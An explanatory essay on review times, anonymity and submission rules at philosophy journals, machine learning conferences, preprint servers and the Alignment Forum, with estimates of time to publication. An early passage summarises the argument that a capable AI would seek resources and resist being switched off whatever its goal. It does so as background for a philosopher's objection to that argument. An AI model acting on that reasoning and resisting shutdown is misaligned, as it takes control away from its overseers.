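# Review speed and anonymity in philosophy journals, machine learning conferences and alignment forums

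## The choices an author faces and the rules behind them

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Much of the writing about it reports experiments, but a good part makes conceptual arguments, which rest mainly on definitions, reasoning or proof. Authors publish these arguments in philosophy journals, at machine learning conferences, on preprint servers and on online forums. These venues come from different disciplines, and they differ in how long a decision takes, who knows the author's name beforehand, and what else the author may do with the text while waiting. Delays matter more for alignment than for most of philosophy, because AI companies release new models every few months and an argument that relies on how models behave can go out of date during review.

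Suppose a philosopher has a new objection to the claim that most goals would lead a capable AI to seek power. The claim rests on the observation that some things are useful for almost any purpose. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess will both do better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch them off. An AI that plans well would therefore have a reason to seek these advantages, and to resist people who stand in the way, almost whatever its final goal. The philosopher replies that "most goals" means little until someone says how to count goals, and that training does not pick goals by any such count. In a shorter passage, the philosopher adds that current chatbots show little sign of seeking power.

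Exclusive submission, the rule that a paper may be under review at only one venue at a time, holds in both philosophy and computer science. American Philosophical Quarterly's *For Authors* excludes articles under consideration elsewhere. Two of the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, have similar rules. NeurIPS forbids authors to send a paper to another archival venue while its own reviewers have it, and ICLR bans parallel submission to any conference or journal. An archival publication counts as the version of record, so its authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference, as the founders of the planned Alignment journal explain. Many workshops are not archival, and NeurIPS lets authors submit the same paper to one of those.

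The larger difference is whether the public can normally read the work during review. Both conferences let authors post a preprint, a version made public before or during review, with their names on it. Philosophy journals vary, and some treat a public draft as a reason to reject the paper.

### Through a philosophy journal

The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS) describes its procedure in more detail than most journals. The editorial office first checks that the manuscript is within the page limit and gives no clue to its author's identity. Even a blank acknowledgements section is not allowed. The Chief Editors then read the paper independently and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting, where they either pass it on or reject it. When an editor rejects a paper without sending it to referees, this is called a desk rejection. At the BJPS, at least two editors make that decision,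 and the author receives no comments. The usual grounds are that the paper is not academic philosophy, contains too little philosophy of science, does not engage with current debates in the field, or makes a point that is too narrow or not novel enough.

The objection about counting goals runs some risk here because it belongs to decision theory and the philosophy of AI at least as much as to the philosophy of science. The risk grows if the philosopher writes it as a short reply to somebody else's paper, since the BJPS holds discussion notes to a much higher standard than full articles and American Philosophical Quarterly doesn't publish them at all. The philosopher may have to expand a four-page objection into a paper with a positive thesis before a journal will consider it.

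A paper that passes the Chief Editors goes to an Associate Editor, who can still recommend desk rejection and otherwise looks for at least two referees. Finding them is often the slow part. The referees assess the paper's interest, originality, importance, competence and scholarship. The Associate Editor reads the paper and their reports, then writes a recommendation, and the Chief Editors weigh all of this at another of their fortnightly meetings. They usually decide at that meeting, but sometimes find a report inadequate and ask for a further referee.

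Journals rarely accept a paper outright on the first attempt. An author can more realistically hope for a revise and resubmit, a verdict asking for changes before the journal decides again. The BJPS allows twelve weeks for major revisions and six for minor ones. It does not promise the same referees the second time, so the author may satisfy one set of objections and then receive another. The editors reject some papers even after several revisions. A review round runs from submission to verdict, and a published paper may have gone through two or three at its final journal, after earlier rounds at other journals.

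Journals differ in who knows the author's name during review. Under double-anonymous review, the author and the referees do not know each other's names, but the editor knows both. Philosophy of Science's *Review process* describes such a model, in which the Editor makes the final decision in consultation with Associate Editors. Under triple-anonymous review, the deciding editor does not know the author's name either. The BJPS works this way, which is why it asks authors not to write to the editors about their papers. So does Res Philosophica, according to the policy a commenter quoted under Leiter Reports' *Transparency about refereeing* (2019). Hiding the author's name from the editor matters most in desk review, when editors decide without outside advice and a famous or unknown name could sway them.

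An accepted article has two publication dates, which readers easily confuse. The online date is the day it first appears on the journal's site. The issue date is the date of the issue that includes it, and can be much later. The BJPS puts the author's final draft online within a few weeks, with a permanent identifier, but warns that print will take a long time. Hiring committees and funders mostly treat the paper as published from the online date. A reader who goes by the issue date may think the argument is much newer than it is.

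### Through a machine learning conference

Conferences take submissions up to a fixed deadline and decide on the whole batch together. At NeurIPS, a philosopher without experiments would most naturally submit to the position paper track, which accepts arguments from reasoning and methods from other disciplines. However, a position paper argues for a view about what should be done, its title has to state that view, and any claims it makes about machine learning systems must have a basis in technical research. The claim that "most goals" has no clear meaning is a philosophical thesis, so the philosopher would have to turn it into advice, for instance that safety researchers should stop inferring risk from the number of goals that favour power. The passage on chatbots would need proper evidence. The final text must also be substantially the work of human authors, with AI used for little beyond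 copy-editing. A formal version of the objection, with theorems, would probably belong on the main track, which has a category for papers whose contribution lies in analyses and proofs. Authors cannot switch tracks later, and the organisers may reject a position paper that clearly fits another track.

On the NeurIPS main track, every author first needs a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews. The authors upload an anonymous paper, which NeurIPS may desk-reject for breaking the format or revealing who wrote it. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read. An area chair, similar to a journal's associate editor, ensures that each paper gets adequate reviews, leads the discussion and writes a summary called a meta-review. The authors can answer each review in writing and may mention new results, but they cannot upload a revised paper, and the recommendation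 is based on the original submission. Area chairs and senior area chairs then decide together whether to accept the paper. NeurIPS has no revise-and-resubmit option, so if a paper needs substantial rewriting, the authors have to submit it as a new paper, there or elsewhere.

Outsiders cannot see any of this during review. After the decision, NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Authors whose paper is rejected have two weeks to choose whether to make it public under their names.

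ICLR publishes its reviews without the reviewers' names. During a discussion period, anyone with an account can comment on a submission, but outsiders must sign their comments. Authors can revise the paper during this period, including its title, although reviewers may ignore changes that depart too far from the original. The reviewers and area chairs then confer in private and decide. Afterwards, the conference attaches the authors' names to every submission, whether accepted, rejected or withdrawn. ICLR argues that people who ask others to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to stand behind it in public, whatever the outcome. This may be the least familiar rule to philosophers used to journals, where a rejection stays between the author and the editors.

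### Through a preprint server or the Alignment Forum

Preprint servers post papers without peer review, but somebody usually checks that each paper belongs there. On arXiv, which most machine learning researchers use, volunteer moderators do this. Since 21 January 2026, a first-time author has also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, as the journalist Jones (2026) reported; before that, a university email address could be enough. A philosopher who has never posted in computer science would therefore need an endorsement from an established author in that field.

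A second rule affects some conceptual work. According to The Decoder, arXiv's computer science section now accepts position papers only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference, while ordinary research papers are unaffected. NeurIPS would not object to a public draft of a position paper, but arXiv would probably refuse to host one until the conference had accepted it. The rule would apply to the objection to power-seeking if arXiv's moderators saw it as a position rather than research, and the author cannot be sure in advance how they will classify it.

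Philosophy has its own servers, PhilSci-Archive and PhilArchive. PhilSci-Archive's *Archive Policy* admits papers of interest to philosophers of science and allows up to five business days for moderation. Since June 2026 the archive has accepted submissions only from academics, graduate students, people with work already in the archive and authors endorsed by such a person. It asks for papers in a stable form and discourages repeated uploads to correct mistakes. PhilArchive, the repository attached to the PhilPapers index, takes a wider range of work, and PhilPapers' *Content Policy and Code of Conduct* admits cross-disciplinary papers of professional quality. Authors can upload new versions to PhilArchive. PhilPapers' *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends citing the permanent link to a particular version, which normally keeps working after a newer one appears, so critics can show exactly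 which wording they were criticizing.

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for researchers in the field, run by the team behind the discussion site LessWrong. The Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, describes two ways to publish there. Members, a small vetted group, post directly. Anyone else's submission enters a queue, and the Forum accepts or rejects it within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. Whatever the outcome, the post goes up on LessWrong in the meantime, where anyone can read and discuss it while the author keeps editing. Members can also promote a LessWrong post to the Forum. The philosopher could therefore get the first objections to the argument on the day of posting, but whether they come from people who have studied the problem depends on luck and the post's popularity.

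### The author's decisions in order

The choice of where to submit first constrains the others, because exclusive submission ties up the manuscript until a decision arrives. The founders of the Alignment journal complain that traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature and that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities. They have an interest in finding fault because they are setting up a competitor, but the criteria above partly support them. A philosophy referee is likely to question what it means to count goals, while a conference reviewer is more likely to ask what anyone should do differently if the objection is right. The philosopher has to decide which of these tests the paper most needs and which readers it is for.

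The order of submission also matters, because a rejection from one venue can make anonymous review at another harder. Journals do not make rejections public, and a philosopher can then submit the same text to a conference. ICLR leaves rejected papers on the web with the author's name and the reviews. It treats them as non-archival, so other venues are free to consider them, but a journal with triple-anonymous review may struggle to find referees who do not already know who wrote the paper. Trying the journal first makes sense for anonymity, but may not for speed.

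An author must also decide whether to post a named draft. A draft brings readers and comments early, and its date shows who had the idea first. The drawbacks depend on the venue. The BJPS permits preprints but warns that they slow review by making it harder to find qualified referees who do not know who the author is. It suggests submitting under a different title with a paraphrased abstract. American Philosophical Quarterly lets authors show a paper to selected colleagues but prohibits open-access distribution before publication, naming Academia.edu as an example. This ban seems to cover LessWrong posts too. The journal's guidelines do allow preprints in university repositories, with a publication statement, so an author in doubt should ask before posting. NeurIPS accepts named preprints, but aggressively advertising a paper under review may count as a violation.

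After a rejection, a philosopher can revise the paper, send it unchanged to another venue, or give up on formal review and leave it as a preprint or a post. Referees' reports help with revision, but a desk rejection without comments gives the author almost nothing to work with. Authors often can't resubmit to the same journal. The Journal of Philosophy, for example, will not reconsider a rejected paper, however much it has changed, unless the editors invite a new submission. At each new venue, review starts over, often with a different length limit and different expectations about the paper's content.

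The last decision, what to do when new models appear, recurs until the paper is published. Unlike the point about counting goals, the philosopher's remark that chatbots show little sign of seeking power is a model-dependent premise, meaning that its truth depends on particular AI systems and can change when companies release new ones. Suppose a new model does show signs of seeking power while the paper is with referees. The author can correct the passage on LessWrong the same afternoon and upload a new version to PhilArchive. At ICLR, the author can make the correction during the public discussion. At NeurIPS, the author can mention the new model in a reply to reviewers but can't change the paper until it is accepted, and even then the title and abstract must stay close to what the reviewers saw. At a journal, the usual opportunity is a revise and resubmit, which may come many months after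 the model's release or not at all.

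## How long philosophy journals take, and why

Philosophers often complain that it takes years to publish a paper. A single review round usually takes a few months at most, but the whole process from first submission to publication takes much longer.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, wrote in his blog post *ethics in publishing philosophy* (2019) that good papers often get five or more rejections before a journal accepts them. If each journal takes six months, the whole process lasts at least three years, which he thought too long for graduate students and for staff without tenure. Five rejections is plausible, but six months is about twice the average that journals now report for papers they send to referees.

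### A single review round

The Philosophy Journal Insight Project (PJIP) collects figures on how journals operate so that authors can compare them. For its survey of 2023, PJIP (2024) received answers from 17 journals and added statistics that 33 others publish on their websites. Few journals had a figure for every question, so each average covers a different set of journals.

| Question | Average | Journals with data |
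|---|---|---|
| Submissions per journal | 278 | 24 |
| Acceptance rate | 21.1% | 50 |
| Time to desk rejection | 14.2 days | 20 |
| Time for external review | 94.7 days | 27 |
| Chance of a revise and resubmit | 16.4% | 20 |
| Papers returned with comments | 45% | 22 |
| Time from acceptance to publication | 91 days | 26 |
| Referee invitations accepted | 44% | 13 |

An author can therefore expect a desk rejection within about two weeks, or a verdict based on referees' reports after about three months. The acceptance rate is an average over journals, so a small journal that accepts most of its submissions counts as much as Ergo, which had 897. The journals that ambitious authors try first are far more selective. Ethics accepted 1.5% of papers, the Philosophical Review 2.2% and Philosophy and Public Affairs 3.3%.

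Springer's journals publish median review times, while most others publish means, according to PJIP's *Philosophy Journal Statistics Pages* (2024). A few very slow cases raise a mean but barely affect a median, so Springer's journals may look a little faster than they would if they published means.

Newer figures from individual journals are similar. In 2024 the BJPS took 13 days to desk-reject a paper, 71 to reject one with reports and 78 to request major revisions. The many quick desk rejections bring its overall average down to 42 days, so an author whose paper reaches the referees can expect to wait nearly twice as long. Some smaller journals have become slower and more selective as they have grown. According to the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy's *acceptance rates and review time*, it received 42 papers in 2021 and accepted 61%, while in 2025 it received 88 and accepted 16.3%.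 Papers that got past its editors waited 64 days for a first decision in 2023 and 80 in 2024.

### What authors report

Since 2009, authors have been able to report their experiences with journals to the Journal Surveys Project of the American Philosophical Association (APA). Sam Andrews, who directs PJIP, analysed these reports in *Insights from the American Philosophical Association's Journal Surveys Project*, on the Blog of the APA. The raw data needed cleaning because 280 authors had entered a wait of zero and one had entered 2,911 months. In the 1,568 usable reports from 2019 to 2023, the average wait for a first verdict was 3.22 months. About 55% of authors waited less than three months, 30% waited three to six, and 15% waited longer. Among the journals with the most reports, Ergo was fastest at 1.47 months and Pacific Philosophical Quarterly slowest at 7.05.

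Little seems to have changed since. In the fifty reports authors filed with APA Journal Surveys between 13 April and 15 June 2026, the median wait was three months and the mean was 3.3. Four authors had waited more than six months. One of them had chosen the Australasian Journal of Philosophy because it advertised a first decision in about three months. The journal took more than six months to find referees and rejected the paper after nine.

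Reports to APA Journal Surveys are voluntary, and the people who file them are not a random sample. Authors who reported on the *Journal of Philosophy* had an acceptance rate of 21.55%, but the journal itself reports accepting 1.6% of the papers it received from March to May 2024. The two figures cover different years, but no plausible change in policy explains a gap that large. People seem much keener to report an acceptance than a rejection.

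The reported waiting times are probably too long as well, since authors who get a quick desk rejection have little to write about. Two thirds of the authors in the 2019–2023 data had received referees' comments, while the journals in PJIP's survey sent comments on only 45% of submissions. If many desk rejections are missing, the authors' average of 3.22 months mostly reflects papers that went to referees, and it is very close to PJIP's average of 94.7 days for such papers. Andrews recommends using the reports to compare journals, not to predict how long a particular paper will take.

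### The Journal of Philosophy's single acceptance

The Journal of Philosophy received 403 papers in the first half of 2025 and accepted one, according to *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number* (2025) on the news site Daily Nous. The statistics caused some alarm among philosophers. The journal rejected 192 papers at the desk after an average of 17 days, and 63 with comments after an average of 77 days. It gave nine papers a revise and resubmit. Another 30 were withdrawn or failed an initial check, and 108 were still waiting for a decision.

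The count included only papers that the journal both received and accepted between 1 January and 1 July, so it left out papers from 2024 accepted in those months. Since outright acceptance is so rare and the revise-and-resubmit verdicts alone had taken 90 days, hardly any paper could have been submitted, revised and accepted in time. Alyssa Timin, the journal's managing editor, wrote in the Daily Nous discussion that it had accepted about 25 papers so far in 2025. It had received three of them that year and twenty in 2024.

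In the same discussion, the philosopher Brian Weatherson noted that the journal had accepted about 90% of papers after a revise and resubmit in the previous year. This allows a fairer estimate of the acceptance rate. If eight of the nine revised papers succeed, the journal will have accepted nine of the 295 papers it had dealt with by July. That is about 3%, which is still very low but twelve times the rate that one in 403 suggests. The journal Ethics avoids the problem by tracking each year's submissions until they are decided. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, pointed out that it received 510 papers in 2022 and had decided on all but one by April 2024. It accepted ten of them.

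The same cut-off affects the journal's waiting times. In spring 2024, the journal took 127 days to reject a paper with comments and 47 days to reject one without. In 2025, it took 77 and 17 days. Timin explained that the editors now rule out more papers early, approach more referees at once and try to decide every week on the papers that are ready. These changes probably helped, but the 2025 averages leave out the 108 undecided papers, which must include most of the slow ones. In the 2024 figures, only 2.9% of papers were undecided.

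The Journal of Philosophy suspended new submissions on 16 January 2026 to work through a backlog of accepted papers, and expected to reopen on 17 August. Authors with a revise and resubmit could still submit revisions. Even when open, the journal may be a poor choice for arguments about current AI models. A student asked on Daily Nous whether it suited work on fast-moving subjects, and Timin replied that "at this time we're not ideally suited to fast-paced debates."

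### From first submission to publication

Exclusive submission turns these waits of a few months into much longer ones, because an author must receive one rejection before trying the next journal. A simple calculation shows roughly how much longer. It makes four assumptions:

- Every journal has the same chance of accepting the paper, whatever earlier journals decided.
- Half of all rejections come from the desk after 14 days, and half follow external review after 95 days.
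- The journal that finally accepts the paper takes 95 days to review it, and revision and re-review take another 155.
- The paper appears 91 days after acceptance.

The 14, 95 and 91 days are PJIP's averages, rounded. The other numbers are guesses. The 155 days are made up of 60 for the author to revise and another 95 for the referees to look at the result.

On these assumptions, the average rejection costs 54.5 days and the final journal takes 341. If each journal has a 20% chance of accepting the paper, the author will need five attempts on average, so four of them fail. Four rejections take 218 days, and publication comes after 559 days, or about a year and a half. If the chance is 5%, there are nineteen rejections on average and the total is about 1,377 days, or 3.8 years. For any chance *p*, the average number of days is:

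54.5 × (1 − *p*) / *p* + 341

Few authors would send a paper to twenty of the most selective journals. Many start near the top and work down. An author who tries up to three journals with a 5% chance of acceptance each, and then journals with a 20% chance, needs about 676 days on average, or 22 months. The complaint that publishing takes years is roughly right for the whole process, even though a single round takes about three months. With either total, several new AI models could come out before the philosopher's paper with the objection about counting goals does.

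The 3.8-year estimate depends heavily on some of the guesses behind it. By July 2025, three quarters of the *Journal of Philosophy*'s rejections had been desk rejections. If every journal had the same share, the estimate would fall to about 2.7 years. But the calculation also ignores papers that fail after revision. Authors who reported to the APA Journal Surveys on *Philosophical Studies* had revised 131 papers at the journal's request, and it rejected 25 of them. Their authors waited through two reviews and then had to start again at another journal.

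The least realistic assumption is that the chances are independent. Papers differ in quality, and a weak one will probably do badly everywhere. Suppose half of all papers have a 35% chance at each journal and the other half have 5%. The average chance is still 20%, but the average number of rejections before acceptance rises from four to more than ten, and the weak papers receive most of them. Many authors would give up long before being accepted. Each rejection should make an author a little less optimistic about the next journal, unless the referees' comments have improved the paper.

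Luck plays a large part too. In a study outside philosophy, *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality*, the scores that two referees gave the same paper had a correlation of only about 0.4. Ivo Welch similarly found in *Does your paper or the draw of the referee matter more* that the paper itself and the referees it happens to get both matter greatly, and that some referees are more generous than others. Leiter Reports' *Just to put journal submissions in perspective* (2022) describes a philosophy paper that one leading journal desk-rejected and another turned down after a revise and resubmit. A third leading journal then published it, and the Philosopher's Annual selected it as one of the ten best papers of the year.

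A paper's luck at one journal is not always independent of its luck at the next, because both journals may ask the same referee. In *Should You Referee the Same Paper Twice, for Different Journals*, Schwitzgebel discusses whether to accept such a request. If referees agree only when they liked the paper the first time, later journals will receive too many favourable reports. If they also agree when they disliked it, one hostile referee can get a paper rejected several times. A specialised paper on alignment is more likely to be sent to the same referee again, because few philosophers are qualified to review it.

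### Why it takes so long

Finding referees can take up much of a review round. At the BJPS in 2024, a referee took 32 days on average to return a report, but it took 50 days from the first invitation to receive two reports. The editors sent about six invitations per paper. Referees can be even harder to find at other journals. A commenter on Daily Nous' *How Can Journals Better Serve Authors*, citing the records of the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, thought it normal to invite ten people for every one who accepts.

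In a discussion of slow journals on Leiter Reports' *A Proposal about Single-Submissions and Timeliness of Refereeing of Articles* (2008), the philosopher Mark Kalderon said he had declined a request to referee a paper because he was already refereeing several others. Two months later the same journal asked him again, having found nobody else. The paper still had no referee, though its author might have imagined that a lazy one was delaying it.

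Editors can invite more referees at once, as the Journal of Philosophy now does. Wallace warned on Daily Nous that the third and fourth choices know less about the subject, and that people find it easier to refuse when they know that others have been asked. Mark van Roojen, drawing on his experience as an editor, said that most papers get a verdict within three months but a few take far longer, because every editor approaches the same busy people. The delays tend to be worst for fashionable topics, and alignment may well be one of them.

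Refereeing is unpaid and does little for a philosopher's career, while jobs and promotions depend on publications. Copeland and Marin (2024), in *It takes a village to write a really good paper*, trace the crisis in peer review to this mismatch, which encourages philosophers to submit papers but not to referee them. They add that some authors, including established ones, now submit unfinished work to get free comments.

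Submissions have grown as well. The BJPS received 403 papers in 2011 and 607 in 2024, after a peak of 706 in 2020. Douglas Portmore, who edits Ethics, had received 378 by 1 July 2026, a few of them obviously written by AI, and thought the year's total might pass 700. He was commenting on Daily Nous' *Utilitas Pausing Submissions, Bringing on More Editors* (2026), which reported that Utilitas had stopped taking new papers because of a backlog. Other commenters pointed to universities in Europe, Latin America and China, which increasingly value articles in English-language journals.

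Several journals now limit submissions. Commenters on Leiter Reports' *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period* (2026) say that Mind and the Philosophical Review allow each author one submission in any twelve months, and that Noûs and Philosophy and Phenomenological Research close to submissions for part of the year. Supporters say this discourages hopeless submissions and keeps waiting times reasonable. A critic replied that the journals are just unwilling to expand. A single unlucky desk rejection can now keep an author from submitting to a journal again for a year, which is also left out of the calculation above.

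Limited space keeps acceptance rates low. The Journal of Philosophy normally prints 56 or 60 pages a month, enough for about thirty papers a year. Paper and ink are a small part of the expense. Editors on Daily Nous named copy-editing, typesetting and administrative staff as the main costs, which online journals also have. The BJPS blames its long delay between acceptance and print on the number of papers that need this work. To shorten the delay, it could pause acceptances, which would hurt early-career philosophers most, or raise its price to pay for more labour.

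Prestige makes the shortage worse, because authors compete for space in the same few journals. Wallace thinks that philosophy suffers more than it needs to because most of its best-regarded journals are generalist, and that the philosophy of science, which has respected journals of its own, works better. Referees also adjust their standards to the journal. One postdoctoral researcher reported that two referees had called a paper good enough for another journal, but not for the leading one in its field. A paper rejected for this reason then goes to another journal, which has to find new referees.

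This repetition uses up much of the available labour. Hayward, in *How To Alleviate the Referee Crisis*, describes a good paper that nine journals reject before a tenth accepts it, after ten editors, ten associate editors and twenty referees have read it. By the calculation above, with two referees per review, a paper with a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal occupies six referees on average before it is accepted, and one with a 5% chance occupies 21. Since people accept only 44% of invitations, editors would have to send about 14 invitations for the first paper and 48 for the second. Low acceptance rates help create the shortage of referees that slows every journal down.

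### Accepting more papers

If journals accepted more papers, fewer would be rejected and submitted again. A commenter on Daily Nous proposed that the Journal of Philosophy accept 100 papers a year, up from about 20, and print only the best 20. At the current number of submissions, the journal would still reject seven out of eight papers.

Charles Pigden, who has refereed for 55 journals over 35 years, objected that there are not five times as many papers worth publishing. He had recommended rejecting about half of the papers he refereed and thought he was doing the world a favour. More papers would make it harder for readers to find the good ones, and each publication would be worth less to its author's career. Kenny Easwaran made the related point that readers' attention does not grow with the number of submissions.

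The point about attention is strong, but Pigden's own figures weaken the point about quality. If he rejected half the papers he refereed, he thought the other half good enough, and most leading journals accept far fewer of the papers they send to referees. He did not referee only for leading journals, and a paper can be fit for one journal and not for another. Still, his experience suggests that the most selective journals reject a good deal of publishable work. He proposed using one referee per paper, which would halve the number of referees that editors have to find but make the result depend even more on luck.

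Hayward suggested that journals could accept more papers without adding pages by publishing shorter articles and putting replies to minor objections in online appendices. Weatherson answered that somebody would still have to edit and typeset the appendices, so the journal would save almost nothing. Hayward thought a plain PDF would do, but Weatherson disagreed because he had seen too many messy manuscripts. Jonathan Weisberg disputed that the shortage of referees comes from a surplus of great papers.

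### Letting authors submit to several journals

The other common proposal is to relax the rule against submitting a paper to more than one journal at a time. The rule's main benefit is that it saves work. If two journals review the same paper and both accept it, one of them has wasted its referees' time, and if nobody notices, the paper may appear twice. The main objection to the rule is that only the author suffers when a journal is slow, and the wait is hardest on graduate students looking for jobs.

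In 2008 a young philosopher proposed on Leiter Reports that if a journal had not decided within 90 days, authors should be free to submit elsewhere without telling either journal. Most of those who replied were sympathetic but thought the plan was unfair to the second journal, which might send the paper to referees and then lose it to the journal that had caused the delay. One commenter suggested giving the second journal first claim on the paper, but two sets of referees would still have to review it. Kalderon added that if journals are slow because they have too many submissions, the plan would give them more.

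Another commenter wanted to abolish the rule for all journals, so that they would have to compete for good papers by deciding quickly. The assumptions above give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose an author sends a paper to five journals at once, each with a 20% chance of accepting it, and tries another five if all of them refuse. The average time to publication falls from 559 days to about 390. The paper also needs about nine referees instead of six, if the other journals continue reviewing it after one accepts. If everybody did this and the extra work made reviews 50% slower, the average would rise to about 505 days. Authors would still publish a little sooner than they do now, but referees would have considerably more work.

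In *Simultaneous submissions without simultaneous peer review*, Manley (2025) proposes a compromise. An author could offer a paper to several journals, then choose one of the interested journals and give it the exclusive right to review the paper. This avoids duplicate refereeing, but it would save little time because it mainly replaces the desk rejections. Those take up 28 of the 559 days in the example with a 20% chance, and 133 of 1,377 days even at 5%.

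Faster review would help more than allowing five submissions at once, and some journals already manage it under the existing rule. Under Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, editors should send out only papers with at least a 50% chance of acceptance and normally reach a decision within six weeks of submission. If the first report is negative, an editor may reject the paper without waiting for a second. Ergo was the fastest journal in the authors' reports, and no author reported waiting more than six months there. If every journal reviewed papers in six weeks, the path of 559 days would take about 347, without any extra refereeing. The drawback is that one unsympathetic referee can be enough to end a paper's chances.

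## How long machine learning conferences and preprints take

Machine learning conferences announce their decision dates before anyone submits a paper, so authors usually know when to expect an answer. The decision takes about as long as it does at a philosophy journal. The field moves quickly mainly because researchers read each other's preprints, often long before any conference has accepted them.

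### The conference calendars

NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) dominate the field. Their deadlines fall in January, May and September. Most of the dates below come from the conferences' official pages, but the dates of ICML's reviews, responses and decisions come from a third-party listing, AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*. For ICLR, the table shows the 2027 conference, whose papers are under review in autumn 2026.

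| | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper deadline | 28 January | 6 May | 16 September |
| Authors see reviews | 24 March | 22 July | 29 October |
| Authors can respond | until 30 March | 27 July to 3 August | 29 October to 11 November |
| Decision | 30 April | 24 September | 9 December |
| Days from deadline to decision | 92 | 141 | 84 |
| Conference opens | 6 July | 6 December | 2027 |

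Philosophy journals spend an average of 95 days on a paper that goes to referees. ICML and ICLR take about as long, and NeurIPS takes more than six weeks longer. A weak paper waits longer at a conference, because a journal would probably desk-reject it within two weeks, while conferences desk-reject mainly papers that break their rules.

Authors also have to wait for a deadline. The three conferences' deadlines are between 104 and 133 days apart, so a philosopher who finishes the objection about counting goals on a random day waits about two months on average before review can begin, even if they are willing to submit to any of the three.

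All three conferences are very large by the standards of philosophy. ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions to its main track and accepted 6,552, or 26.6%. NeurIPS received 21,575 main-track papers in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In 2026 it accepted 7,896 main-track papers, according to Sokolov and Kogan's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026).

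ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 papers, or 27.4%. This rate counts desk-rejected papers and the 5,042 withdrawn papers as failures. Among papers that reached a decision, the rate was 39%. The 27.4% rate is the better guide for somebody deciding whether to submit, since many authors probably withdraw because of bad reviews. Both rates are far higher than those at the leading philosophy journals, which accept from 1.5% to about 3% of submissions.

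Like NeurIPS and ICLR, ICML bans parallel submission to other conferences and journals, except for workshops without published proceedings. It also treats an author's other submissions to the same conference as prior work, which it says is meant to stop people from submitting many small variations on one theme. If a philosopher split the objection into two short papers, each could make the other look too slight to accept. The NeurIPS call for papers also bars authors from submitting a paper to the main track and the position paper track at the same time.

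### Trying again after a rejection

Suppose an author resubmits a paper until a conference accepts it. If each conference accepts 25% of papers and takes four months to decide, and the next deadline is a month after each decision, the paper is rejected three times on average before it is accepted. Each rejection takes five months and the acceptance takes four, so the average total is 19 months.

NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September, eight days after ICLR's deadline, so an author whose paper NeurIPS rejected must wait 120 days for the next ICML deadline. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives that deadline as 22 January 2027. ICML expects to decide on 3 May, just in time for the next NeurIPS deadline if NeurIPS keeps its dates. From then on, authors who wait for each decision before resubmitting get only two attempts a year.

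Let *N* be the average number of days from submitting a paper to NeurIPS until some conference accepts it, and let *M* be the same for a paper that starts at ICML. Assume that the dates repeat every year and that each attempt has a 26% chance, whatever happened before. Then:

*N* = 0.26 × 141 + 0.74 × (261 + *M*)

*M* = 0.26 × 101 + 0.74 × (104 + *N*)

In the first equation, a paper submitted to NeurIPS has a 26% chance of acceptance after 141 days. If it is rejected, the author submits it to ICML, whose deadline is 261 days after that of NeurIPS, and the average wait from there is *M*. The second equation does the same for ICML, where review takes 101 days in 2027. Solving the two equations gives an average wait of 677 days from the NeurIPS deadline (*N*) and 604 days from the ICML deadline (*M*). A paper that starts at ICLR has one extra chance before it enters this cycle, and waits 564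 days on average.

Authors can save time by withdrawing a paper before it is rejected. NeurIPS released its reviews on 22 July, so an author with hopeless reviews had eight weeks to revise the paper and submit it to ICLR. Authors who always predicted rejection correctly could submit a paper three times a year.

| First submission | Average days if the author waits for every decision | Average days with early withdrawal |
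|---|---|---|
| ICLR, September | 564 | 449 |
| ICML, January | 604 | 449 |
| NeurIPS, May | 677 | 467 |

These times are close to the 559 days, including revision and publication, that a philosophy paper needs on average if every journal has a 20% chance of accepting it. Conferences have the advantage of combining a 26% acceptance rate with the highest prestige in their field. A philosopher who submits only to journals that accept 5% of papers needs 3.8 years.

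The assumption that every attempt has the same chance is as doubtful for conferences as for journals, but NeurIPS has tested how much its decisions depend on luck. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. If they had accepted papers at random, they would have disagreed on roughly 35%.

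Most of the agreement came from papers that both committees rejected. In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The experiments also suggest that a paper rejected by the first committee had roughly a one in six chance of acceptance by the second. If a paper's chance of acceptance falls from 26% to 17% after its first rejection and stays there, the average wait for a paper that starts at NeurIPS rises from 22 months to 31. Revision should improve a paper's chances, though neither experiment measured this, so the true average may lie between the two.

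### Why the field still moves quickly

Machine learning researchers read papers on arXiv, where a paper can appear on the day its author submits it, so few wait 22 months to read one. If a paper arrives before 2 p.m. US Eastern time on a weekday, arXiv normally announces it at 8 p.m. that day, though Friday's papers come out on Sunday evening. Moderators can hold a doubtful paper for longer. They check whether a paper is in the right subject category, has the form of a scholarly paper and would interest researchers in that category.

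An author who posted a paper on the day of the NeurIPS deadline in May could therefore have readers the same week. NeurIPS announced its decisions 141 days after the deadline and opened 214 days after it. By then, other researchers may have criticised the paper, tested its claims or built on them. If NeurIPS rejected the paper, they could keep doing so while the author resubmitted it. Ideas can circulate without acceptance, but acceptance still matters for jobs and for readers who need help choosing among thousands of papers.

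ICML lets authors post preprints and give talks during review, provided they do not advertise the work as an ICML submission. ICLR supplies a citation for papers under review that gives the title, year and web address but no authors. Named preprints can reveal an author's identity to referees, a risk the conferences accept.

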